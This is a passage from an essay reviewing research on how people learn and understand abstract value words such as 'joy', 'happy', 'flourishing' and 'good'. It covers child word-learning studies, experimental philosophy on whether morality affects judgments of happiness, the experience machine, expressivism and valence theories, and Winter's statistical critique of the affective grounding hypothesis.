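Many of the words that matter for values, such as "kindness", are abstract, and children learn most abstract words later than concrete ones. One hypothesis is that they learn these words mainly through language, by noticing which words occur together and by hearing explanations. Another is that emotion helps them begin, because a child who connects a word with an emotional state discovers that some words are about what goes on inside people rather than about objects. Both could be true, perhaps at different ages.

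*Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence* (Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco, 2018) begins with adults' estimates of the age at which they learned each of more than 13,000 English words. By these estimates, less than a tenth of a child's vocabulary is abstract before age four, and more than two fifths by age twelve. Positive and negative abstract words came earlier than neutral ones, as the feeling hypothesis predicts. But adults also use a lot of positive language with small children. Among the words the researchers examined in such speech, more than half of the 50 most frequent were positive and none were negative. Children may therefore learn positive words early partly because they hear them often.

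The same researchers tested children aged 6 to 11 in a game about helping a cartoon alien learn English. The children listened to real and invented words, and pressed a green button for a word they knew or a red one for a "funny made-up" word. Half of the 48 real words were abstract and half concrete, with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral words in each half. The researchers matched the words for length and frequency. They analysed the answers of 51 children.

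Children aged 8 and 9 recognized positive abstract words significantly better than neutral ones, but those aged 6 and 7 or 10 and 11 did not. Negative words had no significant advantage over neutral ones at any age. The effect of valence on abstract words did not change significantly with age (p = .072).

If children first learn abstract words through feeling, then feeling should help the youngest most. Ponari and colleagues suggest that the youngest children knew too few of the words for a difference to show, since people usually learn half of them after the age of seven. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment could not properly test the hypothesis at the age that matters most. A child can also recognize a word as English without knowing what it means.

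*The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts* (Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco, 2020) reports a later experiment in which children between 7 and 10 were taught abstract words they did not know. Up to the age of 8 or 9, the children learned emotional words better than neutral ones. It made no difference whether the teaching emphasized feelings or plain facts. The experiment is better evidence for the feeling hypothesis because the children had to learn the words, but the lack of difference between teaching methods fits awkwardly with the idea that children learn such words from emotional surroundings. Perhaps those surroundings matter more to toddlers, who have fewer other clues.

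The language hypothesis also has difficulties. If children learn abstract words mainly through language, those who have trouble with language should find such words especially hard. *Learning Abstract Words and Concepts* (Ponari, Norbury and colleagues, 2018) studied children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning and using language. According to the University of Kent's *Learning abstract concepts*, these children recognized fewer words than their peers and were less able to define them, but the researchers saw no sign that the children had more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. This counts against the idea that abstract words depend especially on language, though it does not show that the children learned them through feeling instead.

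### Words that hold a category together

So far, this section has described joy as a feeling that the child has from the start and the community names. In *Emotion Words, Emotion Concepts, and Emotional Development in Children* (2019), the psychologists Katie Hoemann, Fei Xu and Lisa Feldman Barrett propose that words help to form the category of joy. In their view, moments of joy do not share a single facial expression, bodily state or kind of situation. A baby can feel good or bad, and calm or worked up. When adults say "happy" at a birthday party, in the bath and after a hug, the repeated word prompts her to treat these occasions as alike.

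On this view, a toddler at a party might feel good and excited but not yet feel joy. Knowing joy first-hand would then depend partly on learning how other people use the word, so the two could not be cleanly separated. Other psychologists think that babies have some distinct emotions before they can talk, in which case the word may only draw attention to a feeling they already have. Children get better at naming specific emotions as their vocabularies grow, but we would expect this on either view.

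Anna Borghi, an Italian psychologist, argues that words play a similar role in learning abstract concepts in general, an account she calls "words as social tools". She accepts that all concepts draw on perception and action. But the situations that people call "justice" share few visible features, unlike hats, so Borghi thinks learners rely more on the shared word and on other people's explanations to group them under one concept. If so, abstract words should involve the mouth more than concrete words do, because people learned them through talk and may silently explain them to themselves again.

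In *Grounding Abstractness*, Borghi and Zarcone (2016) tested this with 29 students in Bologna. The students saw a definition on a screen, followed by a word, and responded only if the two matched. They pressed a key with their hand in one block of trials and bit on a key held between their teeth in the other. The ten concrete test words included "hat" and "sand", and the ten abstract ones included "justice", "duty" and "trust".

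The students were faster with the hand by 114 milliseconds for concrete words but only 70 for abstract words. Borghi and Zarcone take the smaller gap as a sign that abstract words activate the mouth. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the students took longer to decide about abstract words and so had more time to get their jaws ready. Some of the concrete words, such as "brush" and "pistol", also name things that people use with their hands, which may have given the hand an extra advantage.

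Borghi and Zarcone left out strongly emotional words, partly because some studies suggest that people process emotion words differently from both concrete and abstract ones. Their experiment therefore has little direct bearing on "joy". Borghi's account seems to fit "flourishing" better, since it has no typical facial expression and people often learn it from explanations. A smaller result, closer to how parents teach, was that the students responded faster after a definition that described something familiar. The definition for "trust" described letting yourself fall backwards, knowing that someone will catch you.

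### Emotion words in other languages

If communities help to decide which occasions an emotion word covers, different communities should sometimes decide differently. *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) maps where languages use one word for two emotion concepts, covering 24 concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. Linguists call this sharing of a word colexification. The English word "funny", for example, can mean amusing or strange. Colexification often suggests that speakers see a likeness between the two concepts.

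The maps varied a good deal. Persian has a word that covers both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety was closely related to fear, but in the Austroasiatic languages it was closer to grief and regret. Language families from nearby regions had more similar maps, which suggests that people partly pick up these groupings from their neighbours.

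In every family, however, valence and arousal best distinguished the emotion words. One would expect this if people everywhere feel pleasure and displeasure and build their vocabularies around the difference. But every community also has practical reasons to distinguish good events from bad ones, and could do so without comparing anyone's feelings. The method also relies on word lists in which someone has already matched local words to a fixed set of concepts such as "joy", so it can miss emotions that are not on the list.

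Whether "happiness" includes good luck has also varied between countries and over time. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2013), in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, compared dictionary definitions from 30 countries and found that 24 mentioned good luck or good fortune. German *Glück*, for instance, can mean either happiness or luck. American dictionaries used to include good fortune too, but later editions of Webster's marked this sense as archaic and concentrated on pleasant feelings. Oishi and colleagues found a related change in books, where "happy nation" became less common over time and "happy person" became more common.

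Happiness is good in both senses of the word, but the older sense refers to a favourable situation and the modern American one to a feeling. A man who inherits a fortune and stays gloomy is happy only in the older sense. Someone who knew only what it is like to feel happy could not work out from that feeling that the heir's neighbours would once have called him happy. Dictionaries record how people use words, so the change in Webster's does not show that Americans came to feel any differently.

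## Is calling a life happy or flourishing a report of how it feels?

Most Americans today would not call the gloomy heir happy, but they might still say that he is doing well. English has several words for a life that goes well, and some depend on feeling more than others. A rough test is whether a speaker can use the word when the feeling is missing. "She is joyful but feels dreadful" sounds like a contradiction, whereas "She is a happy woman but feels dreadful today" does not, because a happy person can feel ill for a day. A man can be doing well in his job and his marriage during a miserable month. A tomato plant or a black market can flourish, and a knife can be good, though none of them feels anything.

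This puts the words in a rough order, starting with "joy", which is closest to feeling, followed by "happy", "wellbeing", "flourishing" and "good". The philosopher Daniel Haybron found some support for this order in informal surveys. His *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness* reports that people use "happy" mainly as a psychological term, whereas "happy life" is closer to wellbeing. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes one of his cases, a deluded man who believes his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. People said the man was happy but lacked wellbeing.

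Even so, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found in *Happiness and well-being* that people apply the terms in the middle of the range, "happy", "doing well" and "good life", based far more on a person's state of mind than on outward conditions.

Philosophers have proposed at least four ways in which the meaning of such words could depend on feeling. A word might name a feeling, express a feeling, stand for a value that feelings represent, or stand for a quality that people know from pleasant experience. An account that suits "joy" may fail for "good", so each account needs testing on the whole range of words.

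### Happiness as an emotional condition

"Joy" plausibly names a feeling. "Happy" is harder to classify, because a person can be happy for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main theories of happiness in the psychological sense. Hedonists identify it with pleasure, and life satisfaction theorists with a favourable view of one's own life. Haybron defends the third theory, that happiness is a good overall emotional condition.

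Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, objects to hedonism because many pleasures do not make anyone happier. A woman may enjoy a biscuit without becoming any happier. Besser explains that Haybron separates central affective states, which make up happiness, from peripheral ones, which may feel good but have no lasting effect on it. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, also counts dispositions as part of happiness, such as a propensity for a relaxed or cheerful mood.

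Suppose two sisters are equally irritated by the same traffic jam. One will have forgotten it by the time she gets home, and the other will be sour all evening, as she is most evenings. The first is happier, although they feel the same while they are in the jam. The greater total pleasure in her life, which a hedonist can point to, is a result of her happiness rather than the happiness itself.

If Haybron is right, "happy" refers to something people do not feel all at once. The first sister is still happy when she is asleep. She knows what a cheerful mood is like, but to know she is happy, she may also have to notice how she has reacted to things over several months.

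Haybron does not extend this account to wellbeing. In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, he bases wellbeing on self-fulfilment, of which authentic happiness is only a part. Even for "happy", he has to explain experiments in which people declined to call characters happy when they felt good but lived badly.

### Would people call a wicked person happy?

Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011), in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, asked people about a woman named Maria, who enjoys her days and feels that there is nothing she would rather be doing. Some read that she was caring and had a great family life and meaningful friendships. Others read that she was vapid, had no real friends and cared only about parties and social status. Both groups rated their agreement that Maria was happy from 1 to 7, and those who read the second description agreed much less.

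Two other groups read that Maria felt terrible and considered her life a failure, and rated whether she was *unhappy*. This time it made no significant difference whether she was caring or vapid. Love and lust showed the same contrast. People were more willing to say that Susan loved her boyfriend if he was kind than if he was cruel, although she was equally devoted to him in both stories. His looks also differed, but they had no significant effect on whether people said she felt lust.

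Perhaps a person has to feel good and live well to be happy, but only has to feel bad to be unhappy. The party-going Maria would then be neither happy nor unhappy. Alternatively, Maria may have felt so terrible in both "unhappy" stories that the ratings had little room to differ.

A larger set of studies followed in *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017), which used stories about characters such as a nurse who gives sick children either vitamins or poison. Every character has many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones and high satisfaction with life, which together make up the usual scientific definition of happiness. Among 269 people who read one version, the good characters scored an average of 6.34 out of 7 for being happy and the bad ones 5.44. The gap was about the same (6.48 against 5.63) among another 184 people who read both versions and so could see that only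 the morality differed. Researchers who study happiness gave much the same answers as everyone else.

In another of the studies, 400 people read about characters whose lives were good or bad. The difference was either moral, such as whether the character cared for sick children or harmed them, or non-moral, such as whether the character had a comfortable job or a terrible one. Half of the readers also learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied.

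| What differed between the lives | What readers knew about feelings | "Happy" rating, good life | "Happy" rating, bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Nothing | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Morality | Character feels good | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Money, job or location | Nothing | 5.76 | 2.57 |
| Money, job or location | Character feels good | 6.49 | 6.20 |

A terrible job greatly affected readers' judgments of a person's happiness only when they had to guess how she felt. Once they knew that she felt fine, the job made no significant difference. The effect of her morality also shrank, but it stayed large. Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is one of the criteria for the ordinary concept of happiness, whereas money and jobs are only clues to how someone feels.

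They also tested whether people were simply reluctant to attribute something good to someone they disliked. They showed 125 people a short lecture on either the benefits or the harms of happiness. The lecture on harms made people value happiness less, but it did not shrink the moral gap. In a further study, people rated a white supremacist terrorist as slightly happier than a shallow liar who used others to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23). If dislike explained the ratings, the terrorist should have scored lower.

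### Hidden misery

Phillips and colleagues asked some people whether a character "feels good" instead of whether she "is happy", to try to rule out the possibility that readers doubted the wicked characters felt as good as the stories claimed. Good and bad characters scored almost the same for feeling good (6.60 and 6.57), but bad characters scored lower for being happy (5.87, compared with 6.59 for good characters).

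In a 2023 draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron reanalysed the answers of people who had read both versions of a story. Sixty-seven per cent had rated the two characters as equally happy, so the other third had produced the whole gap in ratings. These proportions varied by story. About 80 per cent gave the poisoning nurse the same rating as the kind one, but only half gave an uncle who rapes his niece the same rating as one who reads to her at night. Some readers explained that the abusive uncle must be sick, or secretly battling inner demons. Some also thought that a janitor who stole from students to buy alcohol was an alcoholic, and therefore unhappy.

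The original paper supports this suspicion. When Phillips and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for rating two characters differently, about 48 per cent said the characters felt different and only about 22 per cent said morality itself was relevant. The lecture study found a much larger moral gap than the first study (6.27 against 3.88), but this time the researchers did not exclude readers who doubted that the character felt good, which weakens the result.

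For their own experiment, Kneer and Haybron chose wrongs that the wrongdoer's society approved of, since these may trouble the wrongdoer less. One pair of characters was a cheerful slaveholder in the American South and a doctor in the same town, each of whom "sleeps well at night". The other pair was a tribal warrior who tortures captives and a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad men as equally happy. When asked directly, about the same proportion said that by "happy" they meant only a positive state of mind.

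The stories were not perfectly matched. The slaveholder takes "great pleasure" in everyday activities, while the doctor takes pleasure in many of them, which may have slightly favoured the slaveholder. The difference probably did not decide the result, because the direct question doesn't depend on the stories.

Haybron's theory could reconcile the hidden misery with the high ratings for "feels good". If happiness depends on a person's deeper emotional condition, the uncle may truly feel good from day to day and still not be happy. In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, other researchers report that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony and tend to doubt that bad people have it. If they believe a bad person is at peace with himself, they call him happy. This might also explain the judgments about the terrorist, whom readers may have imagined as less divided than the liar.

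Another proposal is that people consider whether a feeling is appropriate when they call someone happy. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014), in *The Good in Happiness*, suggest that happiness is having positive psychological states when one ought to have them. Díaz and Reuter, in *Feeling the right way*, argue that norms also influence other emotion words, and that these norms are not moral. For example, some speakers would hesitate to call a man happy if a painkiller made him feel wonderful at his brother's funeral, even though he has done nothing wrong.

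Most people seem to use "happy" usually to describe a person's state of mind. Some also require the state to be fitting or the life to be decent, and most speakers probably do this occasionally, as in "He thinks he's happy, but that isn't happiness."

Morality affects whether people say someone led "a good life" far more than whether they call him happy or say he was doing well. Kneer and Haybron, in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024), showed 283 people similar stories and asked them to rate each man on all three. Bad character lowered the average ratings for happiness and doing well a little (by 0.36 and 0.43 standard deviations), again because of a minority, but lowered those for "a good life" by a full standard deviation. Participants still rated the bad men near the middle of the scale for leading a good life, much higher than for being morally good, presumably because the men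 enjoyed their lives.

The researchers did not ask about "flourishing". Philosophers often use the word to mean wellbeing, and in that sense most people might say that the slaveholder flourishes. But VanderWeele's questionnaire includes character and virtue, which makes his "flourishing" closer to "a good life". Anyone who tells a machine to promote flourishing should say which meaning they intend, because information about the slaveholder's feelings will not settle it.

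### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine tests whether *wellbeing* could consist only of feeling. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a tank in which scientists could give someone any experiences she liked by stimulating her brain. She would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. If only experiences mattered to how well a life goes, he argued, they would have no reason to refuse.

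But people might refuse to plug in for other reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person plugs in for two years at a time in Nozick's 1974 version, and for life in his 1989 version. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the earlier version, 9 per cent of those who were against plugging in said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist shares this worry, because it is about bad experiences.

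People may also just prefer the life they already have. To test this, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger tells the reader that her whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether she would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this story to 72 students. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed, and when it was that of a millionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

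If people cared most about contact with reality, we would expect far more of them to have left. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes such choices partly to status quo bias (a preference for things as they are) and fear of risk. But about half of the students who knew nothing of their real lives chose to leave, giving up everything familiar for something unknown, which is hard to explain unless reality mattered to them. Those who stayed may have wanted to keep their friends, whom they would not expect to find outside, and that is different from caring only about experiences.

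Weijers tried to remove these influences by asking about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. The stranger must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Of the participants, 55 per cent thought the machine was the best choice for him, but only 16 per cent said they would plug in when Weijers gave them Nozick's own scenario.

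So Nozick's case is weaker evidence than it once seemed, though many people, close to half in the versions designed to remove bias, still put reality ahead of pleasant experience. Their choices also don't settle what they mean by "wellbeing", since a woman could refuse the machine on principle and think she was worse off for it. The deluded man is a better test of the word because people judged directly how his life was going. In earlier studies that Kneer and Haybron describe in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, secret betrayal lowered ratings for "doing well" but usually not for "happy". Both findings suggest that "wellbeing" refers mostly to how a life feels, but also to whether the person is right about it.

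### "Good" as an expression of feeling

When a child shouts "hooray", she expresses joy but does not describe it. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer suggested that moral words work similarly. On his view, someone who says that stealing is wrong adds no fact to the word "stealing", only something like a tone of horror. Charles Stevenson developed the idea in the following years. He thought "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well", so the speaker also tries to influence the listener.

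Stevenson's view explains how two sisters can know all the same facts about their brother's life in a monastery, yet one calls it a good life and the other calls it a waste. On his view they disagree in attitude, and further facts may not settle the matter. The view also explains why Moore's question about any definition of "good" seems to stay open, because no description of a thing amounts to approving of it.

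Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that people also use such words without expressing an attitude. Someone who says, "If a quiet life is good, Anna chose well," may have no opinion about quiet lives. If he later decides that a quiet life is good, he can conclude that Anna chose well. This inference works only if "good" means the same in his original sentence as in his later judgment.

Simon Blackburn replied that the first sentence expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of anyone who approves of quiet lives but not of Anna's choice. But a person with this combination seems to have made a mistake in logic, and Blackburn's account makes it look more like a failing of character. Others say that "good" both describes and expresses, and that the description supports the inference. This is probably the better reply, but its defenders must explain what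 the word describes.

The account works best for "good" and worst for "joy". An envious woman can say that her rival is overjoyed without expressing any joy herself. The account seems half right for "flourishing", since the speaker usually approves but is also describing something. A machine with no attitudes therefore could not sincerely call anything good in Ayer's or Stevenson's sense, although it could still report correctly that someone was joyful.

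### Feelings that represent value

Perhaps the feeling itself presents something as good. Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that valence is a "nonconceptual representation of value". On this view, someone who bites into a ripe peach experiences it as good before she thinks anything in words, much as she can see that one pile of peaches is bigger than another without counting them. If this is right, "good" could be a word for what pleasant feelings represent.

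One argument for this view is that people need a common measure to choose between very different things, such as a warm bath and dinner with a friend. Carruthers thinks valence provides this measure and helps motivate every kind of intentional action. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* summarizes his reasons for treating valence as a single kind of thing, beginning with evidence that one brain system underlies it in all the different emotions and sensations. The article also includes a joking objection that smelling flowers doesn't give the same pleasure as an orgasm.

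The rival view accepts that valence is a single kind of thing but denies that it represents anything as good. Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that a pleasant experience commands the person to get more of it, and an unpleasant one commands them to get less. On this view, a headache amounts to the command "less of this!" and doesn't describe the world. Carruthers (2023) replies with a more detailed account, in which pleasant and unpleasant valence are two types of rough magnitude that can be compared directly, as lengths can.

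Even if Carruthers wins this argument, people correct and extend their use of "good" in ways that valence does not dictate. A smoker's first cigarette of the day feels good to him even when he thinks smoking is bad, and the depressed people Goertzel described have the reverse experience. Carruthers can reply that a feeling may misrepresent value, just as a straight stick looks bent in water. But to know when a feeling is mistaken, people need another way to find out what is good, and that must also contribute to the word's meaning.

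Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has a version of the idea that is closer to engineering. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he calls valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built". By normativity he means the whole domain of desires, preferences and values. He adds that understanding valence would not explain everything in that domain, just as a person who knew all about atoms would still have a lot to learn about the things they make up.

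However, Byrnes uses "valence" somewhat differently from most psychologists. In the introduction to his series, he says that his term is closer to motivation than to pleasure, and he treats valence as part of the brain's system for reinforcement learning. A gambler can badly want another go on a slot machine he no longer enjoys. Valence in this sense could exist without pleasant feeling, so a machine that learned by reinforcement might have it. This could explain how something came to matter to the machine, but it would not show whether the machine knew what joy was like.

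### Goodness as something people feel

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, makes the stronger claim that intrinsic goodness is itself a felt quality, which all positive experiences share. She thinks "goodness" is the only accurate description of what a warm bath and good news have in common. *The feeling of value* (Rawlette, 2016) develops this into a general theory of ethics, on which value is part of conscious experience rather than something out in the world or something people project onto it.

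This theory is attractive because it answers the hard question of how anyone could know what is good. On this view, we know it from experience, as we know what red looks like. The theory would also make acquaintance with pleasure necessary, because a speaker who had never felt it would lack the basic sample of goodness and might learn which things people call good without knowing what they have in common.

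A critic will say that "pleasure feels good" and "pleasure is good" are separate claims, and that Rawlette gets from one to the other only because both contain the word "good". When a bully enjoys humiliating a classmate, everyone can admit that it feels good to him and still ask whether anything about it is good. Rawlette can answer that the pleasure is good in itself, but the humiliation is bad enough to make the whole event bad. This is consistent, and anyone who doubts that the pleasure is good may be thinking of the whole event. But many people believe that the bully's enjoyment makes the event worse, and they do not seem to misunderstand the word "good".

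Rawlette's account ties "good" to "joy" much more closely than ordinary speech does. It implies that a good knife is good because of the pleasant experiences it helps to produce, which is plausible. The deluded man is a harder case. If goodness is only a quality of experience, his life should be going very well until he learns the truth, but most people in Haybron's survey denied that he had wellbeing. At most, people may first learn what goodness is from pleasant experience, before others teach them to apply the word more widely.

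### Describing and evaluating at once

We learn almost nothing about what an act is like from hearing it called "good", but we learn more from "cruel", because a cruel act has to involve suffering, or at least indifference to it. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as courage and treachery *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison. "Flourishing" is fairly thick when people apply it to a human life, because it suggests health and growth as well as success.

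Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "cruel" can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could, with "cruel" combining a description, such as "deliberately causing suffering", and disapproval. Someone who didn't share the disapproval could use the description alone.

John McDowell doubted this in a 1981 paper. People do not call everything that deliberately causes suffering cruel. For example, they do not call a physiotherapist cruel for bending a stiff knee, even though the physiotherapist knows it will hurt. McDowell thought a speaker has to understand what people object to in past cases of cruelty to decide which new cases are cruel. An outsider who had a list of past examples but did not understand the objection would eventually misapply the word.

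Defenders of separation reply that the outsider could find a more complicated description that fits all the cases. They may be right, but nobody has produced one for "cruel", and ordinary speakers do not consult one. In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise. They analyse a thick concept into a thin evaluation and an incomplete description, which speakers use the evaluation to complete. "Cruel" might mean something like "wrong because of how it causes suffering". This analysis separates the two parts, but a speaker still needs both to apply the word.

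People can say that the black market is flourishing while wishing that the police would close it, so the word does not always express approval. They mean that it is growing and doing well by the standards of a market. The standard for people is less obvious. A man who lives alone with four thousand books and sees his brother twice a year may be flourishing or wasting away. His neighbours may disagree about which, even if they all know how he spends his days and how cheerful he usually is.

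In *True Happiness*, Phillips and colleagues instead compare "happy" to "scientist", which they call a *dual character concept*. A physics professor who runs experiments but does not care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people also say she is not truly one. A curious child with no training may truly be a scientist, but not in the first sense. Each sense has its own criterion, whereas the evaluation in "cruel" depends on the suffering. If "happy" works like "scientist", this would explain why most people call the slaveholder happy while a few insist that he isn't truly happy.

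To learn the first sense of "happy", an outsider would only need to know how people feel, or have reliable signs of it. To learn "flourishing" or "cruel", if McDowell is right, he would also need to understand why anyone cares whether a life is flourishing or an act is cruel. A man who has never been lonely might correctly call every lonely person in his village unfortunate, because he has seen how the others treat them. But when a new neighbour arrives who lives alone, has no visitors and says that she likes it, he has to judge whether anything is missing from her life.

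## Do people draw on feeling when they understand abstract value words?

A man who has been lonely may judge whether a new neighbour is lonely by imagining how he would feel living in her house for a week. He could also apply what he knows about lonely people without drawing on his own feelings. Psychologists have looked for signs that people routinely draw on their own feelings, perhaps without noticing, when they read abstract words such as "dignity" or "joy".

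The idea comes from research on concrete words. *Interoception* (Connell, Lynott and Banks, 2018) cites the finding that brain areas that process smells become active when someone reads "cinnamon". Some psychologists infer that understanding the word involves partly re-creating the experience of smelling cinnamon. They need another account of how people understand "democracy", because democracy has no smell to re-create.

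Two older theories explain abstract words mainly through language. According to dual coding theory, people store concrete words as images and verbal associations, but abstract words mostly or only as verbal associations. According to the context availability model, people understand a word by connecting it with other things they know, and concrete words have more and stronger connections. Researchers proposed both theories to explain why people usually recognize concrete words faster than abstract ones.

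In 2011, Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues argued in *The representation of abstract words* that both theories leave out feeling, and proposed that emotion does for abstract words roughly what the senses do for concrete ones. In their account, the meaning of every word combines information from sensory, motor or affective experience with information from language, such as which words tend to occur together. The senses and movement usually contribute more to concrete words, while affect and language contribute more to abstract words. This is the most general form of the affective grounding hypothesis. It is a claim about averages, so a few unemotional abstract words such as "plausibly" do not refute it.

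### The speed of abstract words

To test the older theories, Kousta and colleagues gave 58 English speakers a lexical decision task, in which people see strings of letters and press a button as quickly as possible to say whether each is a real word. The 40 concrete words and 40 abstract words were matched in pairs on 12 properties, including length, frequency, and how easily people can picture what the word means or think of a context for it. If the older theories were complete, this matching should have removed any difference in speed. But people recognized the abstract words faster, in an average of 568 milliseconds versus 590 for the concrete ones.

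The researchers suspected that valence was responsible, because they had already found that people recognize positive and negative words faster than neutral ones. Their abstract words included "joy", "horror", "grief" and "paradise", while the concrete ones included "office", "lamp" and "ounce". They therefore ran a second experiment with 774 words that people rate as close to neutral, such as "golf" and "menu". This time people recognized abstract and concrete words equally fast. A third experiment used 480 words from the whole range of valence. People recognized the abstract words faster, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for valence and arousal.

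These results fit the hypothesis well, but Kousta and colleagues stress that people still respond faster to concrete words overall, and respond faster to abstract words only when the words' other properties are equal. Most abstract words are hard to picture, so to match them with concrete words the researchers had to find exceptions, such as "demon", "angel" and "hell". These exceptions may have been unusually emotional, since earlier work that the researchers cite had found that emotion words are easier to picture than other abstract words. They also analysed existing data on 903 and 2,330 words, which they had not matched by hand, and found the same small advantage. But those analyses also compare abstract and concrete words that are equally easy to picture, so the findings may apply more to words like "demon" than to words like "aptitude".

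Another limitation of the task, shared by the alien game that Ponari and colleagues gave to children, is that people only have to recognize "joy" as an English word. Its meaning must affect their speed, since nothing in the letters shows that joy is pleasant. But perhaps they recognize it quickly because pleasant and unpleasant things attract attention. People also notice their own names quickly, and nobody thinks this makes a feeling part of a name's meaning.

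### A region near the front of the brain

Vigliocco and colleagues (2014) looked for a more direct sign of emotion in brain scans, concentrating on the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain associated with emotion. Activity there varied with valence when people read abstract words, but not concrete ones. Once the researchers accounted for valence and arousal, abstract words no longer produced extra activity in this region. They still produced more activity than concrete words in a part of the left frontal lobe involved in language. Even so, the researchers thought the evidence counted against giving language the main role in abstract knowledge.

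*Abstract concepts and emotion* (Winter, 2023) reports that later research failed to find the same difference between abstract and concrete words in this region. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because an emotional response can come after understanding. A woman who reads the word "redundancy" in an email from her employer may feel frightened because she has understood it.

### Sensations inside the body

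Most of this research uses word norms, which are published averages of people's ratings of words. Ratings of valence cannot show whether people connect a word with anything they feel. Someone may rate "fraud" as very negative simply because he knows that it is a crime and ruins people.

Connell, Lynott and Banks used more informative ratings. People rated 32,229 words and short phrases from 0 to 5 for how much they experience each thing by hearing, tasting, touching, smelling, seeing, and "by sensations inside the body". This last sense, interoception, had the highest of the six ratings for 13.6 per cent of the abstract words, but for only 3.0 per cent of the concrete ones.

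So interoception matters more for abstract words, as the hypothesis predicts. But it is the highest-rated sense for only about one abstract word in seven, while sight is the highest for two thirds. Interoceptive ratings are strong for "serenity" and "sadness", moderate for "belief" and "wrong", and weak for "democracy" and "aptitude". A high interoceptive rating does not always reflect emotion, since "jetlag" and "pancreas" also rate higher on interoception than on any other sense.

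For words like "joy", the most useful result comes from Connell and colleagues, who compared 547 emotion words with 547 other abstract words. They matched each emotion word with one of the same type that was about as abstract and about as positive or negative, such as "angst" with "trickery". Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, ranked first among the senses for 64.0 per cent of the emotion words but only 16.3 per cent of the others. People evidently think trickery is about as bad as angst, but they don't feel it inside their bodies in the same way. A word can therefore have strong valence without much connection to bodily feeling, which is a problem for experiments that use valence to measure feeling.

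Emotion words also differ from one another. Interoception came first for 86 per cent of words related to fear and about the same share of words related to sadness, compared with 65 per cent for happiness and 42 per cent for love. It came first for both "joy" and "happy".

To check whether people think of their bodies only because the question asks about them, the researchers used existing data on how quickly and accurately people recognize 19,041 words. People generally recognize a word more easily if they strongly experience what it refers to through at least one sense. The researchers could predict recognition better when they counted interoception as a sense alongside the traditional five. This suggests that bodily sensations affect how people process words even when nobody asks about them.

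However, ratings of this kind do not show that the raters are drawing on a feeling. A woman who has never been seasick can confidently say that people feel seasickness inside their bodies. She may have learned this from someone who has been seasick.

### Winter's critique

The linguist Bodo Winter tested the statistical pattern on which the general hypothesis depends. Concreteness ratings measure, roughly, how far people can perceive what a word refers to. If we plot English words on a graph, with valence from left to right and concreteness from bottom to top, neutral words tend to be higher than very negative or very positive ones. The average forms an upside-down U. Researchers test for it by fitting a curve:

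concreteness = a + b × valence + c × valence²

If c is clearly negative, the curve is an inverted U and emotional words are more abstract on average. If c is about zero, there is no such curve.

Winter fitted this curve to ratings in ten languages. When he analysed them together on a common scale, c was −0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.33 to −0.10), so the pattern is not limited to English. But he found no inverted U in Cantonese or Mandarin, although the study that supplied the Mandarin ratings had reported one. The Cantonese data covered only 290 words.

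The pattern is also weak. The curve explains 10.5 per cent of the variation in concreteness in the English data that Vigliocco and colleagues used, and 2.8 per cent in the larger set that Ponari and colleagues used in their work on children. It is therefore hard to predict how concrete a word is from how positive or negative it is. Winter points out that words of every degree of concreteness occur at every level of valence.

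He also shows that a minority of words can produce the curve. He simulated 100 words, gave each a random valence and a random concreteness, and found no reliable curve. He then added 30 simulated words that were concrete and neutral, as "shelf" is, and the usual test found a significant inverted U (p = .02).

Next he went back to the original hundred words and added 40 abstract words instead, half of them negative and half positive. This also produced a significant curve (p = .04), so a researcher who looked only at the curve could not tell which kind of added words had produced it. In the first case, the curve comes from words like "shelf", and no abstract word needs to have any special connection with emotion. In the second, a small group of words really is both abstract and emotional, and "joy" and "grief" might belong to a group like that.

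Winter then used a program to sort real words into groups according to their position on the graph. It found three groups in the first English dataset and four in the second. When he allowed for these groups, the inverted U disappeared from the first dataset and turned into a slight upright U in the second. In the other languages, the results varied:

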